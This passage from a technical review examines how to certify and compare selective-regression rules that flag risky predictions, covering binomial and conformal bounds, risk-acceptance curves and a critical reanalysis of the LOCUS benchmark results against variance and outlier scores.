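None of the 13 benchmark datasets is big enough. The largest has 5,400 validation records, and even if a threshold accepted all of them and none had a large loss, the certified rate would be 10.3%. Barreto and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which picks the threshold whose observed rate is closest to the target, but they describe it as a heuristic without a guarantee.

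A user who fixes a single threshold in advance needs far fewer validation inputs. If the true large-loss rate among accepted inputs is r, the chance that k accepted validation inputs include no large loss is (1 − r)^k, which is 9.8% for r = 10% and k = 22. So if 22 accepted inputs have no large loss, the user can certify a rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence. At a 70% acceptance rate, that takes about 32 validation inputs instead of 13,000.

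The same reasoning works when some losses are large. The certified rate is the highest r at which a count no higher than the observed one would still have a probability of at least δ. Certifying 10% takes 38 accepted inputs if one has a large loss and 52 if two do. This is called an exact binomial bound because it uses the true probabilities of the counts instead of a general inequality.

This bound applies to the basic LOCUS rule because the user chooses its threshold, τ, before seeing any validation losses. The King County dataset provides about 2,160 validation houses. If the rule accepts 15.8% of them and 5% of those have large losses, as in the median run, there are 17 large losses among 341 accepted houses. The binomial bound on the large-loss rate is then about 7%, compared with 63% for the joint bound.

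### The price of searching for a threshold

The 22-input test's guarantee no longer holds if the user tries many thresholds and keeps one that passes. Each threshold whose true rate is above 10% has up to a 10% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of them passes can be much higher.

A simple correction divides the failure probability δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, each test may fail with probability 0.1%, and certifying a large-loss rate of at most 10% takes 66 accepted inputs, none with a large loss. With 1,000 thresholds it takes 88, because the required number grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds.

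Wang and colleagues rejected this kind of correction, but their method has no separate failure probability to divide, so they would have to divide the allowed rate of large losses. With 1,000 thresholds, an allowed rate of 10% would become 0.01%, which takes more than 10,000 calibration inputs to check.

The user can also avoid the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure. A mistake then occurs only if the first threshold whose true rate is too high passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. If the strictest threshold accepts too few validation inputs to pass, testing ends immediately.

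Two newer papers give methods that certify the mean loss among accepted inputs after a search. The large-loss rate is a special case of this mean. Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, study classifiers that return a set of possible labels. They use one threshold to decide which inputs to accept and another to decide how many labels to include. One version of their method computes both thresholds once. It keeps the mean loss among accepted inputs within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the data are independent draws, the candidate thresholds form a finite grid and the loss lies between 0 and 1.

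The calculation has the same form as LOCUS's certificate, but with a smaller margin of √(ln(4m/δ)/(2N)) in the numerator, where m is the number of candidate pairs of thresholds. With 2,000 validation inputs, 70% accepted, δ = 10%, 100 candidates and no large losses, it certifies a large-loss rate of at most 6.8%. Allowing for 2,001 candidates raises this only to 7.9%, so LOCUS's 24% comes mostly from a loose inequality, not from the number of thresholds it covers.

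Xu and colleagues' experiments don't show how large this version's drawbacks are in practice. They used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, for calibration, and set a 70% acceptance rate and a 10% limit on the mean loss. For δ = 10%, their formula allows a mean loss of at most 7.9% on the accepted calibration images, even with only one candidate pair. They report a mean loss of 9.6% on test images, which suggests that the experiments used narrower margins than the theorem requires.

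Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, use margins that shrink when the losses vary little. For each candidate, they assign each accepted validation input its loss minus the limit, and each flagged input zero. If the true mean of these values is at most zero, the mean loss among accepted inputs is within the limit, so they can test the limit without dividing one uncertain quantity by another. The candidate passes if the observed mean plus a margin is at most zero. Most of the margin is proportional to the standard deviation of the values, which is small when large losses are rare.

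Their certificate also covers the acceptance rate and usefulness, measured as the total value of accepted predictions minus a penalty for each flag. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure either reports that no candidate qualifies or returns one whose mean loss is within the limit, whose acceptance rate is above a floor chosen by the user, and whose usefulness is at least a stated amount. This requires independent draws, losses with a known upper limit, m candidates fixed before anyone looks at the certification data, and at least 32·ln(32m/δ)/a certification inputs, where a is the acceptance floor. For 100 candidates and δ = 10%, that is about 660 inputs for a floor of 50% and about 33,000 for a floor of 1%.

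The table compares what the different calculations certify from the same 2,000 validation inputs, of which 1,400 are accepted, with δ = 10%:

| Calculation | Thresholds covered | No large losses | 70 large losses (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | any number | 24% | 29% |
| Xu and colleagues | 100 | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| Yu and Liu | 100 | 2.0% | 9.6% |
| Exact binomial, δ divided by 100 | 100 | 0.5% | 7.1% |
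| Exact binomial | one, fixed in advance | 0.2% | 5.8% |

The oldest and simplest method gives the tightest result for large-loss rates, but it works only for losses that are either 0 or 1. A user who wants to limit the mean squared error needs one of the other methods and an upper limit on the loss. Yu and Liu also use part of their failure probability to certify acceptance and usefulness, which the binomial rows do not cover.

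In Yu and Liu's simulations, 150 of 480 runs produced a certified threshold, and none of those thresholds violated its limits. On ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, their risk bounds were about ten times tighter than those of a valid alternative, though the two tied at the highest acceptance rate. On ADE20K, an image-segmentation dataset, they used a 0-or-1 loss, and a simpler bound did better because the losses varied more. They did not test the method on regression.

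### Guarantees for batches and for a fixed acceptance rate

A certificate applies to the particular rule a user has built, and it fails with probability δ. Bai and Jin's guarantees have no δ, but they hold only on average over calibration sets, so a particular rule may do worse than the limit.

Their method for batches limits the average share of large losses among the accepted inputs in a batch. Suppose there are 999 calibration houses, 100 new houses and a limit of 10%. For 0-or-1 losses, a version of the method works as follows:

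1. Sort the new houses by score.
2. For each k, count the calibration houses with large losses whose scores are no higher than that of the k-th new house.
3. Find the largest k for which this count is below k, and accept the first k new houses.

If k is 60, roughly 600 calibration houses have scores in the same range, and fewer than 60 of them had large losses, so the estimated large-loss rate is about 10%. The guarantee requires the calibration and new houses to be exchangeable. The general method also requires a loss between 0 and 1, so an error in dollars has to be capped and rescaled first.

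A batch in which the rule accepts nothing counts as having a large-loss rate of zero, which matters most for small batches. If houses arrive one at a time and the rule accepts a fifth of them, the average rate over batches is only 10% when half of the accepted houses have large losses. For a batch of one, the guarantee is the same as the joint one. As batches grow, the average approaches the large-loss rate among accepted inputs, so an office that values houses one at a time gets a much weaker guarantee than one that processes a hundred at a time. In a large batch, however, the decision on one house depends partly on which other houses are in the batch.

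In simulations with 1,000 calibration inputs and batches of 100, Bai and Jin compared their method with thresholds based on general inequalities that hold for all thresholds at once, which LOCUS's certificate also uses. Both kept the error within its limit, but the inequality-based thresholds accepted far fewer inputs. The basic batch method was also somewhat cautious. Dividing the evidence for each input by a random number between 0 and 1 let it accept more inputs without breaking the guarantee, but its decisions can then change when the user reruns it on the same data.

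Bai and Jin also applied the method to a random forest that predicts how long patients stay in intensive care. They used 1,000 patients for calibration and kept the average squared error of accepted predictions close to the chosen limit.

The other version of Xu and colleagues' method gives an exact accepted-set guarantee for one new input if the user fixes the acceptance rate first. It includes the new input when computing the threshold, which keeps the accepted calibration inputs and an accepted new input exchangeable, so the method can limit the mean loss given acceptance. A threshold computed only from calibration inputs would break this exchangeability because it would treat the new input differently from the rest. The method therefore requires a new calculation for every new input.

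Their method meets the loss limit by adding labels to the prediction set. A deployed predictor that returns a single price cannot do this. They leave regression to future work, but their exchangeability result applies to any kind of data. Suppose the threshold accepts the new house and 99 calibration houses. The ranking argument then applies within this group, so, given that the rule accepted the new house, its loss exceeds the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration losses with probability at most 10%.

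If the 90th smallest loss is $55,000, a user with a tolerance of $70,000 has the assurance they wanted. If it is $90,000, the accepted predictions are not good enough at that acceptance rate. Lowering the acceptance rate until the figure falls below $70,000 would invalidate the guarantee, because the threshold would then depend on the calibration losses.

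## How much residual error does a lower acceptance rate remove?

Flagging more inputs lowers the residual error only if the newly flagged inputs have larger losses, on average, than those still accepted. This difference varies widely between datasets. In the benchmark runs of the tree version of LOCUS, flagging the riskiest 29% of King County houses lowered the large-loss rate from 30% to 18.8%. On power plant data, flagging 26% of inputs lowered it only from 30% to 27.5%.

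### Drawing the curve

A curve of residual error against acceptance rate shows this trade-off for one predictor and one score. The user draws it by sorting a labelled test set by score, accepting the inputs one at a time from the lowest score up, and recording the residual error after each step. The test set must be separate from the data used to fit g and the score.

The six King County houses that Barreto and colleagues print are enough to show the calculation. The table gives the mean loss among accepted houses under three rankings:

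| Houses accepted | Ranked by loss quantile, α = 10% | Ranked by label standard deviation | Ranked by realized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $11,910 | $187,830 | $2,850 |
| 2 | $12,440 | $99,870 | $7,380 |
| 3 | $9,240 | $70,900 | $9,240 |
| 4 | $53,890 | $53,890 | $53,890 |
| 5 | $153,410 | $153,410 | $153,410 |
| 6 | $329,230 | $329,230 | $329,230 |

House C has the lowest estimated label standard deviation, $17,150, so a user who ranks by that score accepts it first. But g's prediction of its price is off by $187,830, and the mean loss falls as the user accepts the next three houses. Barreto and colleagues chose these houses as illustrations, so the table is not evidence about which score is better in general.

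Accepting one more input raises the mean loss exactly when that input's loss is above the current mean. For a large population, let R(c) be the residual error at acceptance rate c, and m(c) the mean loss of the inputs right at the threshold. The slope of the curve is then

R′(c) = (m(c) − R(c)) / c.

If the score ranks inputs by expected loss, m(c) never falls as c grows, so it is never below R(c), the average over the inputs already accepted. Lowering the acceptance rate therefore never raises the residual error. If the ranking is poor, m(c) can be below R(c), and flagging more inputs then raises the residual error. This happened with the support vector machine on the fish toxicity data of Denis and colleagues.

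A curve from a finite test set also moves up and down by chance, mostly at low acceptance rates. With 20 accepted inputs, one more large loss raises the large-loss rate by five percentage points.

### Between hindsight and random flagging

Ranking inputs in hindsight by their realized losses gives the lowest possible curve. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use such a curve as the ideal for classifiers. The idea also applies to the large-loss rate if we count a prediction as correct when its loss is at most τ. If 30% of all losses exceed τ, the hindsight ranking accepts the other 70% of inputs first. Its large-loss rate is zero up to an acceptance rate of 70% and (c − 0.7)/c at any higher acceptance rate c. Random flagging gives a large-loss rate of 30% at every acceptance rate, and a misleading score can give a higher one.

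A real score is computed before the outcome is known, so it can use only the features x. The best such score ranks inputs by exceedance probability, and its curve depends on how widely that probability varies. The table compares two invented markets, both with an average exceedance probability of 30%. The probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 60% in one market and between 20% and 40% in the other.

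| Acceptance rate | Hindsight | Best ranking, 0% to 60% | Best ranking, 20% to 40% | Random flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 3% | 21% | 30% |
| 50% | 0% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| 70% | 0% | 21% | 27% | 30% |
| 90% | 22% | 27% | 29% | 30% |

The gap between a score's curve and the hindsight curve has two parts. The first, between the hindsight curve and the curve for the best ranking from x, is the same for every score. Only a better predictor, more informative features or a higher tolerance can reduce it. The second is ranking error, which a better score could remove. Rabanser and Papernot split the first part into label noise and the limits of the model, but that step relies on classification. Their formula for the ideal curve also covers only losses of 0 or 1. To get the ideal curve for the mean loss, the user has to sort the realized losses, as in the last column of the house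 table.

Rescaling a score without reordering the inputs does not change the curve. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on image classifiers, a common recalibration method made the stated probabilities more accurate but barely reduced the gap, while averaging five networks reduced it more. The calibration step in LOCUS also leaves the curve unchanged when it only rescales the bounds.

A user can check for ranking error by training a richer loss model and comparing its curve of error against acceptance rate with the old score's curve on new data. If the new curve is lower, the old score had ranking error. The old score may still have ranking error if the curves match, because both models may have missed the same pattern.

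### When no score can help

The large-loss rate of any accepted set is the average probability, across its inputs, that the loss exceeds the threshold. If that probability is 30% for every input, the rate is 30% whichever inputs the rule accepts.

When the probabilities vary a little, there is a limit to what any score can achieve. Let s be the standard deviation of the exceedance probability across inputs. The reduction in the large-loss rate, multiplied by c, equals the covariance between an input's exceedance probability and whether the rule flags it. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, here s and √(c(1 − c)), so

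reduction ≤ s√((1 − c)/c).

At an acceptance rate of 70%, flagging can lower the large-loss rate by at most about 0.65s, where s is the standard deviation of the large-loss probability across inputs. If s is five percentage points, the reduction is at most about 3.3 points. The same limit applies to the mean loss if s is instead the standard deviation of the expected loss.

The 11.2-point fall on the King County data implies that s is at least about 18 points there. On the power plant data, the two standard versions of LOCUS reached 27.5% and 28.7% when they accepted about three quarters of inputs. On *star*, a dataset of school test scores, they reached 29.0% and 28.6%. These results are close to those of random flagging. Either the chance of a large loss hardly depends on the recorded features, or both loss models failed to learn the relationship. The first explanation is plausible for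 the power plant, since every detector that Altieri and colleagues tried also performed poorly there.

### What the default rule accepts

With its threshold at τ and α at 10%, LOCUS accepted very different shares of the 13 benchmark datasets. These are medians over 30 runs for the two standard loss models, with 30% of all losses above τ:

| Dataset | Trees: acceptance rate | Trees: large-loss rate | Network: acceptance rate | Network: large-loss rate |
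|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy | 5.3% | 4.3% | 52.9% | 2.3% |
| Superconductivity | 28.3% | 2.5% | 34.6% | 3.0% |
| Medical spending | 4.7% | 2.6% | 33.1% | 5.3% |
| Bike rentals | 28.0% | 1.6% | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| House prices | 15.8% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 4.9% |
| Protein structure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.2% | 3.9% |
| Airfoil noise | 6.3% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 7.1% |
| Electric grid | 1.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 16.7% |
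| Concrete strength | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Power plant | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| School test scores | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Red wine | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White wine | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A run that accepts no inputs has no large-loss rate, so the rates in the lower rows come from the few runs that accepted any, and those often accepted only one or two. These rates vary widely. For red wine with the tree model, the 5th percentile of the large-loss rate was 0% and the 95th was 80%.

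On six of the 13 datasets, at least one of the two models accepted more than 10% of inputs, and the large-loss rate in those cases was between 1.6% and 5.3%, well below the 10% target. On the other seven, the rule accepted too few inputs for the rates to be informative. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Barreto and colleagues' description of the rates as "close to the target across nearly all datasets".

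The rates fall below 10% because α limits the exceedance probability of each accepted input, not the average across them. In the invented market with probabilities between 0% and 60%, a perfect rule with α = 10% accepts the safest sixth of inputs, whose average exceedance probability is 5%. The King County results are almost the same, with 15.8% of inputs accepted and an exceedance rate of 5.0%. A user who wants an average of 10% in the invented market could set α to 20% and accept a third of inputs.

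The choice of loss model affects how many inputs are accepted far more than it affects how well they are ranked at high acceptance rates. On the protein data, the tree model accepted nothing in the median run and the network accepted 11.2%. But when Barreto and colleagues moved the threshold until each model accepted about 71%, the large-loss rates were 23.9% for the tree model and 23.6% for the network. The tree model's bounds were probably too high for the safest inputs, but it separated the riskiest inputs from the rest about as well as the network did. Low acceptance under the default rule therefore does not prove that a score ranks inputs badly.

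The LOCUS variant that raises bounds where data are sparse usually accepted somewhat fewer inputs when combined with the network. On the superconductivity data, it lowered the acceptance rate from 34.6% to 29.2% and the large-loss rate from 3.0% to 2.3%.

Combining the default results with those at about 70% acceptance shows what the user gives up by moving the threshold. The figures below are approximate because they combine medians:

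| Dataset and loss model | Accepted by default | Accepted only at the looser threshold | Flagged at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy, network | 53% of inputs, 2% with large losses | 18% of inputs, 29% with large losses | 29% of inputs, 81% with large losses |
| House prices, trees | 16% of inputs, 5% with large losses | 56% of inputs, 23% with large losses | 29% of inputs, 58% with large losses |

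On the wave-energy data, the additional inputs accepted at the looser threshold were about as risky as an average input. The overall rate at that threshold was lower, at 8.9%, because it included the very safe inputs accepted by default.

### Choosing τ, α and the threshold

The tolerance τ should depend on the consequences of an error. For example, it could be the smallest error that forces an office to redo a valuation. If harm grows steadily with the error, without such a threshold, expected loss is a better score than a loss quantile. Otherwise, the user can keep the acceptance threshold at τ and adjust α.

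Suppose an office sorts 1,000 validation houses by the estimated probability that the loss exceeds its $70,000 tolerance, then divides them into five groups of 200. The groups contain 4, 12, 24, 50 and 110 large losses. Each large loss costs the office $2,000, and a $400 review prevents it.

| Acceptance rate | Large-loss rate in the last group accepted | Large-loss rate among all accepted | Average cost per house |
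|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | $400 |
| 20% | 2% | 2.0% | $328 |
| 40% | 6% | 4.0% | $272 |
| 60% | 12% | 6.7% | $240 |
| 80% | 25% | 11.3% | $260 |
| 100% | 55% | 20.0% | $400 |

To minimize cost, the office should accept a house when its exceedance probability times $2,000 is at most $400. This means setting α to 400/2,000, or 20%, and accepting the first three groups. At 60% acceptance, the average cost is $240, with $80 from large losses and $160 from reviews. If reviewers also make mistakes, so that 5% of reviewed houses still have a large loss, the average cost of a flag rises to $500. α then rises to 25%, and the fourth group breaks even.

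If the office can review only 20% of houses, it raises α until the rule accepts 80%. Measured against the validation prices, the large-loss rate is then 11.3%, and reviewing another 20% of houses would save $20 per house overall.

**Limiting the large-loss rate.** Suppose at most 10% of accepted houses may have a large loss. The highest acceptance rate in the table that meets this limit is 60%, which corresponds to an α above 10%. Barreto and colleagues' tuning heuristic would break the limit by choosing 80% acceptance, because the large-loss rate there, 11.3%, is closer to 10% than the 6.7% at 60% acceptance. They also suggest requiring a minimum acceptance rate, since a setting that accepts very few inputs can match the target by chance.

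For all three goals, the office should measure the chosen rule again on fresh data, because choosing a setting by its validation results makes those results look too good. If the goal is to limit the large-loss rate, the exact binomial bound on the fresh data gives a guarantee.

### What single-number summaries hide

Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is the average residual error over all acceptance rates. This average can favour the wrong score. Suppose one score swaps the first and third groups in the example, and another swaps the fourth and fifth. Their large-loss rates are:

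| Acceptance rate | First and third swapped | Fourth and fifth swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| 60% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Average | 11.8% | 10.3% |

The second score has the lower average, but an office that accepts 80% of houses would have far fewer large losses with the first.

The area also depends on both the accuracy of g and the quality of the ranking, so it favours predictors that are already accurate when the user accepts everything. Rabanser and Papernot summarize the gap between the two curves by subtracting the area under the hindsight curve, which gives the "excess" area. If 30% of losses exceed τ, the hindsight curve averages about 5%. In the market with exceedance probabilities between 0% and 60%, the best ranking averages 15%. No score based on x could remove this excess of 10 points, so it is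 not room for improvement.

AUROC measures only how well the score separates large losses from small ones. It doesn't depend on how common large losses are, so a user can't infer the residual error from it alone.

Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, examine whether such metrics rank models by their value to a user who can flag inputs. In their regression setting, a model predicts a mean and a variance, and the user applies the variance rule, with a loss equal to the squared error for each accepted input and λ for each flagged one. They call a metric "decision-aligned" if, for some weighting of the possible values of λ, it ranks models exactly as the user's weighted average loss would.

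The area under the curve and the AUROC for detecting errors both fail this test, as do two measures of calibration error. The user's total cost is a sum over inputs, so changing one prediction has the same effect on it whatever the other predictions are. With a ranking metric, the effect can depend on the other predictions. Suppose two inputs both have a true value of 0, and the model predicts 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the second input's predicted variance is 1, raising the first input's variance from 0.01 to 100 lowers the area from 0.75 to 0.25. If the second input's variance is 0.0001, the same change leaves the area at 0.25. With λ = 0.5, the change lowers the total cost by 0.5 in both cases, because the user now flags the first input.

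Mean squared error ignores the predicted variance, so it matches the user's cost only if the cost of flagging is infinite. The usual training loss for Gaussian networks, the negative log-likelihood, comes closer. If all variances and flagging costs are above some small number ε, this loss ranks models by their average cost over all flagging costs λ, with weights proportional to 1/λ². Half of the total weight then falls on flagging costs between ε and 2ε, which are close to zero.

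Schneider and colleagues propose choosing plausible weights for λ and reporting the weighted average cost itself. Their default weights are highest where the cost of flagging is 10% of the variance of Y. In tests with ten regression models on five datasets, this metric agreed best with the models' actual costs, partly because they drew the test costs from the same weights. It was still among the best metrics when they drew the costs from very different weights.

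A case study on wind power gives weaker support. An operator sells electricity a day ahead and can decline to bid when the forecast is too uncertain. Schneider and colleagues ranked the models by each metric and by profit in December 2024, then measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Their two metrics had the highest median correlations, both 0.16, against 0.09 for mean squared error and −0.07 for the area under the curve. The 5th to 95th percentile ranges for their metrics, −0.16 to 0.38 and −0.11 to 0.42, both include zero, although Schneider and colleagues describe the agreement as stable and positive.

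For a rule with a tolerance, the equivalent summary is the average cost per house over a plausible range of review costs. In the office example, if a review costs $300, the 60% rule costs $200 per house and the 80% rule costs $240. If a review costs $500, both rules cost $280. So the 60% rule is at least as good at both prices, which you can't tell from the area under the curve.

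## Do loss quantiles sort inputs better than variance in experiments?

In the only direct comparison, LOCUS left fewer large losses among accepted inputs than a label-variance score did on nearly every dataset. However, the variance score was badly built and often accepted more inputs than LOCUS. About half of LOCUS's wins remain after accounting for these problems. No published study seems to have tested loss quantiles against stronger variance scores, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions. In related experiments, those scores sometimes did better than models of the loss.

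### Thirteen datasets at about 70% acceptance

Barreto and colleagues trained a random forest of 300 trees on 40% of each dataset, built the LOCUS scores on another 40%, and used 10% for validation and 10% for testing. For each score, they chose the threshold that accepted about 70% of the validation inputs, then measured the large-loss rate among the accepted test inputs. They repeated this 30 times per dataset. Accepting every input would give a large-loss rate of 30%.

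The experiments compared LOCUS with an estimate of label variance from neural networks and with an outlier score from an *isolation forest*, which rates an input as unusual if only a few random splits are needed to separate it from the rest of the data. The table gives median large-loss rates, with the best of the four LOCUS versions in the last column.

| Dataset | Outlier score | Label variance | Best LOCUS version |
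|---|---|---|---|
| Wave energy | 34.8% | 23.0% | 8.8% |
| Medical spending | 36.4% | 24.8% | 14.0% |
| House prices | 34.8% | 26.6% | 18.8% |
| Bike rentals | 30.1% | 28.4% | 20.0% |
| Superconductivity | 24.0% | 25.8% | 18.0% |
| Electric grid | 31.5% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Airfoil noise | 31.0% | 27.5% | 23.1% |
| Protein structure | 28.0% | 27.4% | 23.5% |
| White wine | 29.9% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Red wine | 30.2% | 28.8% | 26.4% |
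| Concrete strength | 33.5% | 27.7% | 25.3% |
| Power plant | 28.9% | 29.7% | 27.5% |
| School test scores | 29.1% | 29.0% | 28.6% |

Picking the best of four versions after seeing the test results favours LOCUS a little, but the standard tree version by itself had a lower rate than the variance score on 12 datasets and tied with it on the school test scores. On the school data, the four versions ranged from 28.6% to 29.3%, on either side of the variance score's 29.0%. On the power plant data, one version had a rate of 29.2%, slightly worse than the outlier score. Barreto and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they describe the LOCUS rates as substantially lower than both baselines on every dataset.

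The outlier score's results are so strange that we can learn little from them about outlier detection. On eight datasets, the inputs it accepted had large losses more often than the average input. On the medical data, the figures imply that only about 14% of the inputs it flagged as unusual had large losses, less than half the overall rate. Unusual patients may have been easier to predict, but a reversed sign in the score would produce the same pattern, and common software for isolation forests gives lower scores to more unusual inputs. The outlier results for bike rentals are also identical at the 5th percentile, the median and the 95th percentile of the 30 runs, which wouldn't happen if the random splits had differed.

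### The six houses

The six King County houses show how the scores can disagree at the $70,000 tolerance.

| House | Realized loss | Loss quantile, α = 50% | Loss quantile, α = 10% | Label standard deviation | Flagged as outlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,208,360 | $294,060 | $1,276,520 | $104,750 | yes |
| B | $551,480 | $203,000 | $554,590 | $104,070 | no |
| C | $187,830 | $38,640 | $188,920 | $17,150 | yes |
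| D | $2,850 | $17,940 | $67,930 | $76,950 | yes |
| E | $11,910 | $17,270 | $43,580 | $25,100 | yes |
| F | $12,970 | $24,870 | $67,210 | $31,170 | no |

LOCUS flags A, B and C, the three houses with large losses. The outlier rule misses B and flags D and E, whose predictions were good. Label standard deviation correctly ranks A and B as the least safe of the six houses, but it ranks C as the safest.

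These six examples look chosen for effect, because the losses of A, B and C all fall within about 5% of their loss quantiles at α = 10%. A loss quantile is not a forecast of the loss. If the estimates for C are right, half of houses like it have losses below $38,640, and few have losses as close to the upper quantile as C's.

### A variance estimate that is close to zero

The variance baseline uses the identity Var(Y | x) = E(Y² | x) − E(Y | x)². One neural network estimates the first term and another the second. This works if the networks learn means, as they do when trained with squared error. Barreto and colleagues trained them with absolute error, and predicting the median minimizes absolute error.

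If Y is always positive at x, squaring doesn't change the order of its values, so the median of Y² is the square of the median of Y. The estimated variance is then zero, however widely Y varies. It is also zero if Y is always negative.

The score estimates variance as the median of Y² minus the squared median of Y. Because the targets were standardized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this affects inputs whose outcomes are far from the average. Suppose Y is normal at x with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The true variance is 0.25, but the median of Y² and the squared median are both 4, so the estimate is 0. At an input with the same spread and a mean of 0, the median of Y² is about 0.11 and the squared median is 0, so the estimate is 0.11. Inputs with typical outcomes therefore get higher risk scores than inputs with extreme outcomes, even when their label variance is the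 same. For inputs with extreme outcomes, the score mostly reflects the networks' fitting error.

The label standard deviations in the house table come from the same kind of estimate, so this flaw may explain the low figure for house C. LOCUS beats this particular score, but the comparison doesn't show how it would do against an accurate estimate of label variance.

### Unequal acceptance rates

The variance rule also accepted more test inputs than intended. Its median acceptance rate was between 79% and 92% on nine of the 13 datasets, while LOCUS was usually within a few points of 70%. A rule that flags fewer inputs can remove fewer large losses, so the rates in the main table are not a fair comparison on those nine datasets.

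The published figures allow a rough correction for the difference in acceptance rates. On the house data, the variance rule accepted 80.8% of houses, and 26.6% of those had large losses, which is 21.5% of all houses. Since 30% of all houses had large losses, the other 8.5% were among the 19.2% that the rule flagged, so about 44% of flagged houses had large losses. To match LOCUS's acceptance rate of 71.3%, the rule would have to flag another 9.5% of houses. If its score ranks houses sensibly, these should be no riskier than the houses already flagged, so at most about 44% of them should have large losses. The large-loss rate among accepted houses would then be at least 24.2%, still well above LOCUS's 18.8%.

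The same calculation for all nine datasets gives these results, which are approximate because they combine medians:

| Dataset | Variance rule: acceptance rate | Variance rule: large-loss rate | Variance rule: best case at LOCUS's acceptance rate | Best LOCUS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 79.4% | 24.8% | 21.9% | 14.0% |
| House prices | 80.8% | 26.6% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Bike rentals | 88.2% | 28.4% | 25.3% | 20.0% |
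| Electric grid | 79.0% | 29.4% | 29.1% | 24.0% |
| Superconductivity | 82.4% | 25.8% | 22.0% | 18.0% |
| Airfoil noise | 82.8% | 27.5% | 25.1% | 23.1% |
| Power plant | 92.2% | 29.7% | 28.7% | 27.5% |
| Concrete strength | 80.6% | 27.7% | 26.3% | 25.3% |
| Wave energy | 88.1% | 23.0% | 8.1% | 8.8% |

The ninth row, for the wave-energy data, changes most. It had the largest gap in the main table, but the variance rule flagged only 12% of inputs, and about 82% of those had large losses. For the variance rule to tie with LOCUS, 79% of the next 18% of inputs in its ranking would also need to have large losses. It would be remarkable for the rate to fall so little, so LOCUS probably ranks these inputs better, but the published figures can't rule out a tie.

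On the other four datasets, the two rules accepted similar shares of inputs. LOCUS's advantage was 3.9 points on the protein data, 3.5 on white wine, 2.4 on red wine and 0.4 on the school test scores. The most reliable gains are therefore those on the medical, house, bike, electric-grid, superconductivity and protein data, which range from about 4 to 8 points after the correction and are larger than the usual variation between runs.

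### Adjusting α or the threshold

In theory, adjusting α with the threshold fixed at τ should do at least as well as adjusting the threshold with α fixed at 10%. Barreto and colleagues tried both approaches on all 13 datasets. For the two standard versions of LOCUS, adjusting α gave the lower rate in 20 of 26 cases, and the average gain was 0.4 percentage points.

The direction of the results fits the theory, but slight differences in acceptance rate explain part of the gain. On the medical data, adjusting α lowered the tree version's large-loss rate from 15.7% to 14.0%, but it also lowered acceptance from 73.1% to 71.1%, which could account for most of the improvement. On the protein data, adjusting α raised the tree version's acceptance by two percentage points and its large-loss rate from 23.9% to 24.6%. Adjusting α and moving the threshold are both reasonable at 70% acceptance, and on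 some datasets the choice between them matters much less than the choice of loss model. On the wave-energy data, for example, moving the threshold gave a large-loss rate of 15.2% with trees and 8.9% with the network.

### Ensemble variance against models of the loss

LOCUS differs from the variance baseline in two ways: it learns from g's realized losses, and it ranks inputs by an upper quantile. The experiments can't separate these effects because they include no expected-loss score, which would have been easy to add because a model that predicts the loss distribution also gives its mean. The experiments also leave out ensemble variance, which a random forest provides with little extra computation through the spread of its trees' predictions.

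Pugnana, Mougan and Nielsen (2023), in *Model Agnostic Explainable Selective Regression via Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a variance score on 69 datasets. Their method retrains the predictor on many random resamples of the training data (the bootstrap) and uses the results to estimate the distribution of the prediction error at each input. It then flags inputs whose error distribution has high variance. A second version uses the width of a 95% interval instead.

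The experiments compared these scores with two models of the squared residuals. The "plug-in" method of Denis and colleagues learns from residuals on the training data. The other method uses cross-validation, so each residual comes from a predictor that was not trained on that input. Another method in the comparison ranks inputs by the width of a conformal interval.

The main tests used XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. At a target acceptance rate of 50%, accepting inputs by bootstrap variance reduced the mean squared error by about 45.6% on average, compared with 10.8% for the plug-in method. The scoring exaggerates this gap because Pugnana and colleagues counted a run as having no improvement if its acceptance rate fell too far below the target. The plug-in method met its targets in only about 41% of runs, compared with roughly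 90% or more for the others, so its low average reflects badly placed thresholds as well as poor ranking.

The cross-validated method didn't have this problem, and bootstrap variance still beat it by a statistically significant margin at 75% and 50% acceptance. This is evidence that a loss model doesn't always beat a variance score. A loss model has to learn from noisy individual errors, whereas a bootstrap score can directly measure where the predictor is unstable.

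The result depended on the predictor, however:

- With single decision trees, which overfit easily, both bootstrap scores were significantly better than the competing methods.
- With linear regression, the plug-in method ranked first, but its lead over the cross-validated method and bootstrap variance was not significant.
- With random forests, the tests found no significant differences except that conformal interval width did worse.

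The random-forest result is the most relevant to LOCUS, which used a random forest as its deployed predictor. It suggests that a good ensemble variance score might have performed much closer to LOCUS than the one it was compared with. But Pugnana and colleagues measured mean squared error and modelled expected loss, so their results don't show whether accepting inputs by a loss quantile would leave fewer losses above a tolerance.

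### Would the calibration data have been better used for training?

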